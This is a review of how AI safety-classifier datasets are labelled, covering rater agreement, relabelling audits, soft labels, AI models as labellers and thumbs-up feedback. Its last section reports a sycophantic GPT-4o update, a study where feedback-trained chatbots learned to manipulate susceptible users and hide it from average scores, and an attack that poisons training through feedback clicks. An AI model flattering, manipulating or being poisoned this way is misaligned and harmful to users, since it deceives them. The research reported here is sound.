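*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) had three people label each of the 1,725 prompt-response pairs in its test set, WildGuardTest. The researchers took the majority verdict and removed items on which no two people agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was an option. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was higher on whether the chatbot had refused (0.72) than on whether the prompt (0.55) or the response (0.50) was harmful. The researchers then inspected the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human verdict, but this check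 could not find mistakes that GPT-4 shared with the majority.

*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) also used majority votes, from at least three of its 12 labellers. The labellers judged whole conversations, so a conversation could count as unsafe because of the prompt even if the chatbot had refused. Three AI models therefore voted on the responses in the conversations they had labelled unsafe.

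Three datasets from 2026 use other procedures. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined items from nine earlier datasets into GuardZoo and had three AI models relabel them. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, built AIMS from prompts that classifiers had found difficult. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) introduces JudiBench, which covers requests and answers that involve images. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) describes an older dataset, Civil Comments, which keeps the share of people who called each comment toxic.

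| Dataset | Labellers per item | How a label is accepted | Agreement | Split items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, larger version | 3.3 on average | Apparently no combined label | 82% | Stay in with conflicting labels |
| WildGuardTest | Three | Majority | Kappa 0.50–0.72 | Removed if no two people agree |
| Aegis 2.0 | At least three | Majority | About 74% | Majority decides |
| GuardZoo | Three AI models | Unanimity | Unanimous on 62% | People decide |
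| AIMS | One for most prompts | Each verdict stands | Kappa 0.55 | Repeated prompts keep every verdict |
| JudiBench | Two | Agreement, plus an AI check | 86%, kappa 0.76 | Three other people vote |
| Civil Comments | Up to ten | Share who said "toxic" | Not applicable | Share records the split |

The datasets differ in difficulty and in what labellers had to decide, so their agreement figures don't show which dataset is better. AIMS contains only hard prompts, so its labellers had more reason to disagree. The JudiBench figure measures agreement on what a safety system should do, such as warn the user or ask for a review.

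JudiBench's rule adds votes only for disputed items. If two people disagree on 14.5% of items and three more vote on those, each item takes an average of 2.4 human judgements, before counting the adjudicator and the extra disputes that an AI model raises. However, the adjudicator and a second AI model propose answers before the vote, so the three voters may follow a suggestion instead of judging independently.

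### What discarding contested items does

A developer who keeps only unanimously labelled items gets cleaner labels but a misleading picture of borderline prompts. Suppose the developer has a group of borderline prompts, each of which 60% of people would call harmful, and three randomly chosen people label each prompt. All three will agree on only about 28% of the prompts, and they will label about 77% of those harmful. A majority vote would label about 65% of the whole group harmful.

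Discarding items with split labels also reduces the share of borderline prompts. If one prompt in five is borderline, and 98% of people agree on each of the others, the share falls from 20% to 7%. A classifier trained on the remaining items has few borderline examples to learn from and becomes overconfident about such prompts. It may then refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or allow harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. A test set filtered in the same way would contain too few borderline prompts to reveal the problem.

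Training on contested items can even help a classifier with clear cases. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers on items that labellers had generally agreed on and had labelled with confidence. With majority labels, adding less certain items to the training data raised the F1 score from 66.9 to 70.2 on tweets about Covid vaccines, and from 65.2 to 67.1 on Covid disinformation. The added items also made the training sets larger, which may explain some of the gain.

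Some developers give contested items their own category. *DT-Guard* (2026) has a "borderline" label alongside "safe" and "unsafe", and Ghosh and colleagues let labellers choose "needs caution". The operator of a guard model can then decide whether to block or allow these cases. Labellers can still disagree about what is borderline.

### What relabelling audits found

Ferrao and colleagues had six university students relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTest and a larger training set. Without seeing the original labels, the students reached a different verdict on 27.5% of the prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts that a group of classifiers scored as 35% to 65% likely to be harmful, so this figure is not the error rate of the whole collection.

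Much of the change may also be ordinary disagreement between labelers. If about half the labels were "harmful", the students' kappa of 0.55 means that two of them would disagree on about 22% of prompts, so replacing one careful student's labels with another's would change nearly as many labels as replacing the original ones did.

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) examined cases where their AI system, which judges responses against written policies, disagreed with the human labels in existing test sets. They found several harmful responses that human labellers had marked safe, but these selected examples cannot show how common such errors are. Some of their corrections also reflect a difference in policy rather than a labelling mistake. In one case, they argued that an answer recommending cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes should be labelled "unsafe" instead of "safe",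 because the policy they applied forbids harmful misinformation. A labeller applying a narrower policy could have correctly marked that answer safe.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an audit in which a company, Astroware AI, reviewed test items that its own guard model had apparently got wrong. The company attributed 51.5% of these 1,420 failures to incorrect test labels and 45.6% to model errors, and considered the rest ambiguous. When the model had classified a prompt as safe but the test label said harmful, the company judged the model correct 77% of the time. These prompts included requests for a joke about men and for 20 ways to rephrase "I hate you". When the model had classified a prompt as harmful but the label said safe, the company judged the model correct only 3% of the time.

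Correcting the labels raised the smaller model's F1 score from 0.909 to 0.953 and lowered the share of harmful prompts it missed from 9.5% to 3.1%. The company calls these figures conservative because it had not reviewed every failure. But it reviewed only cases where the model and the test label disagreed, so it could not find errors they shared. If a model agrees with the labels on 9,300 of 10,000 prompts and half of the other 700 labels are wrong, correcting those 350 labels raises its measured accuracy from 93% to 96.5%. If 2% of the 9,300 agreed labels are also wrong, its true accuracy is only 94.6%. The company also judged the labels by the written policy it had used to create the model's training data, which favours the model.

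The audits found errors in different directions. Astroware AI mostly found harmless prompts labelled harmful, while the students in Ferrao's study changed slightly more labels from safe to harmful (15.2% of prompts) than from harmful to safe (12.3%). Prompts designed to trick a chatbot account for much of the change from safe to harmful. The students changed 18.7% of those prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7% of the others.

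Broad labels seem to be more stable than detailed ones. For *ATBench* (2026), graduate students checked every record in a test set of actions by AI agents, which can use tools such as email and web browsers. They changed few safe-or-unsafe labels, but in 129 unsafe records they corrected 165 details, such as where the risk came from or how the agent had failed.

Corrections to training labels have had a smaller measured effect than Astroware AI's corrections to test labels. When Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts with the students' labels, its F1 score rose from 0.800 to 0.811. The guard model in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) lost about 0.8 points out of 100 for each 10% of training labels that the researchers corrupted at random. It still scored 80.6 with 30% corrupted, though errors that labellers share would do more damage than random ones.

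### When disagreement is not error

If disagreements were only slips, different groups of people would give similar average ratings. Two datasets collected enough ratings to test this.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains people's safety ratings of conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 173 raters from the US and India judged 990 conversations, with about 60 to 70 raters per conversation. In the other, 123 US raters each judged all 350 conversations. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyses both parts and reports that ratings varied with combinations of ethnicity and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. It also reports that Indigenous and South Asian raters were especially sensitive to how severe the harm was.

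Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI-generated images in *Whose View of Safety?*, which introduces the DIVE dataset. More than 600 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, rated about 1,000 images together with the prompts that produced them. Groups differed significantly in how harmful they found the images, and the differences depended on the type of harm.

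Many ratings are needed because small samples produce misleading gaps between groups. If two groups each supply 30 ratings of one reply, and half of all people would call it unsafe, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 25 percentage points about one time in 20. Differences averaged over hundreds of conversations are much more reliable, but they describe groups and cannot predict how a particular person would vote. Dividing 123 raters by age, gender and ethnicity at once also leaves only a handful in each group.

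A related problem is that labellers far from a political dispute may not recognise its insults. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international initiative, began a pilot in India in 2023 to address this. *Towards a crowdsourced framework for online hate speech moderation* describes how several local annotators from diverse backgrounds labelled each tweet about Indian electoral politics, to produce openly documented training data for hate-speech classifiers. Platforms could use the results to show harmful posts to fewer people instead of removing them. The researchers planned to add memes and posts that mix English with Hindi or Bengali, and GPAI's *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers* (2024) gives an update. The first stage was a proof of concept, so it is evidence that such labelling is feasible, but not that it produces a better classifier.

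### Keeping the votes, and still deciding

A developer can preserve disagreement by training on *soft labels*, which give each possible answer a share instead of choosing one. Wu and colleagues also used labellers' own confidence. If someone was 70% sure of one category and named a second choice, the first received 0.7 and the second 0.3. They then averaged these shares across labellers.

On the vaccine tweets, this raised the F1 score from 70.2 with majority labels to 74.5. Adjusting each person's confidence for how often others agreed with them raised it to 75.2. The classifier's predicted probabilities also became more accurate. Most of the improvement came from asking people how confident they were, since single labels weighted by confidence gave 73.1, while soft labels without confidence ratings gave only 71.0.

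Another option is to choose explicitly whose votes count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts how each labeller would judge a comment, and its operator chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed.

Suppose 80 people from one group and 20 from another rate a chatbot's reply. In the larger group 30% call it unsafe, and in the smaller group 80% do. Overall, 40% call it unsafe, so a majority vote would allow the reply. If each group counts equally, the figure is 55% and the reply would be blocked. Under a majority vote, whoever recruits the raters determines how much each group's opinion counts by choosing how many people to recruit from each.

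A deployed filter must still block the reply or let it through, but a developer who keeps the votes can set the limit later and choose a different one for each product. A homework tutor for children might block a reply if 20% of people object, while a tool for historians might require 60%. Setting these limits is a policy decision. The cost formula for k-of-n rules does not apply here because it uses the probability that an item breaks a rule, and 40% of people objecting does not mean there is a 40% chance that the reply is unsafe.

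Some questions have answers that do not depend on opinion. For example, a chemist can determine whether a response's instructions for making a poison would work, but the share of lay raters who find the text alarming is poor evidence of this.

### AI models as labellers

Developers increasingly use AI models to label safety data because human labelling is slow and expensive. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label many of WildGuardMix's training responses and checked 500 items against human majority votes. GPT-4 matched the majority on 92% of prompt labels and 95% of refusal labels, but on only 82% of labels for whether a response was harmful, which was also the question people agreed on least.

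AI models disagree with one another about as often as people do on some of this material. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of AI models disagreed on the labels for 10% to 20% of BeaverTails items. The crowdworkers' agreement rate implies that they disagreed on about 18%.

In a narrower task, Ferrao and colleagues asked an AI judge whether a description of a user's intent was badly wrong. The judge agreed with an expert on 74% of 100 cases, while a second person agreed with the expert on 80%.

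High agreement on a balanced sample can hide missed violations. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compared an AI judge with people on 152 responses, half of which the judge had labelled safe and half unsafe. People agreed with 98.2% of the "safe" labels and 88.7% of the "unsafe" ones. At these rates, the judge would catch 98% of unsafe responses if it labelled half of all responses unsafe, but only 85% if it labelled 10% unsafe. In the second case, there would be nine times as many "safe" labels as "unsafe" ones, so the 1.8% of "safe" labels that were wrong would account for a larger share of the unsafe responses. The 85% estimate is rough, since 1.8% of the 76 responses labelled safe is between one and two responses.

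The human labels used to test AI judges can also be unreliable. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested AI judges on 534 items labelled by one person. When a judge disagreed with this person, the judge may have been right. With only one labeller, the researchers also could not measure how often people would disagree with each other.

In some datasets, AI models now supply most of the accepted labels. Mo and colleagues call GuardZoo human-annotated, but 20,133 of its labels are the unanimous verdicts of three AI models. People settled only the 12,327 items on which the models disagreed. For *Protect* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed new labels for publicly available safety datasets, and the researchers checked samples of its changes. Checking only changes would miss any original errors that Gemini left in place.

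Mistakes can also pass from one dataset to another. Rao and colleagues trained the guard model WildGuard partly on labels from GPT-4. Ghosh and colleagues then chose the three AI models that labelled responses in Aegis 2.0 by how closely their verdicts matched WildGuard's. GPT-4's mistakes could therefore have influenced Aegis 2.0, even though GPT-4 labelled none of its responses. Blind human review of a random sample would help reveal such errors.

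### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Chatbot users also supply labels when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These clicks are easy to collect and come from real conversations, but like reports on social media, they come only from people who choose to respond. They also measure satisfaction rather than safety. Someone who gets help with a scam may well click thumbs-up, and the victim can't rate the response.

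*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

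For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer one point more than a flattering one, while user feedback gives the flattering answer four points more. If feedback has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer still scores 0.2 points higher overall. If the weight rises to 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and further training will favour flattery.

OpenAI had evidence of the problem before the release. The model's behaviour seemed slightly off to some expert testers, but automated tests and a small user trial looked good, and the company trusted the users' response. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy directly.

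A reward based on users' approval can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An average safety score could easily miss this behaviour.

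Feedback is noisy even when users are honest. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied messages, such as requests for clarification, that users wrote after an unsatisfactory answer. Training on the content of these messages improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed how a single attacker could exploit a chatbot's feedback buttons. The attacker asks the chatbot to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then clicks thumbs-up whenever it picks the false one. If the developer later trains on those clicks, the chatbot becomes more likely to repeat the falsehood to other users. In experiments, the method could insert false facts into the model and make it write insecure code.

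Developers can reduce these risks by limiting each account's influence and by using clicks to choose conversations for review, not as a direct reward. Reviewers would judge each conversation without seeing the user's click. They would also need a random sample of conversations that received a thumbs-up or no click, since a user who enjoys a harmful answer has no reason to complain about it.
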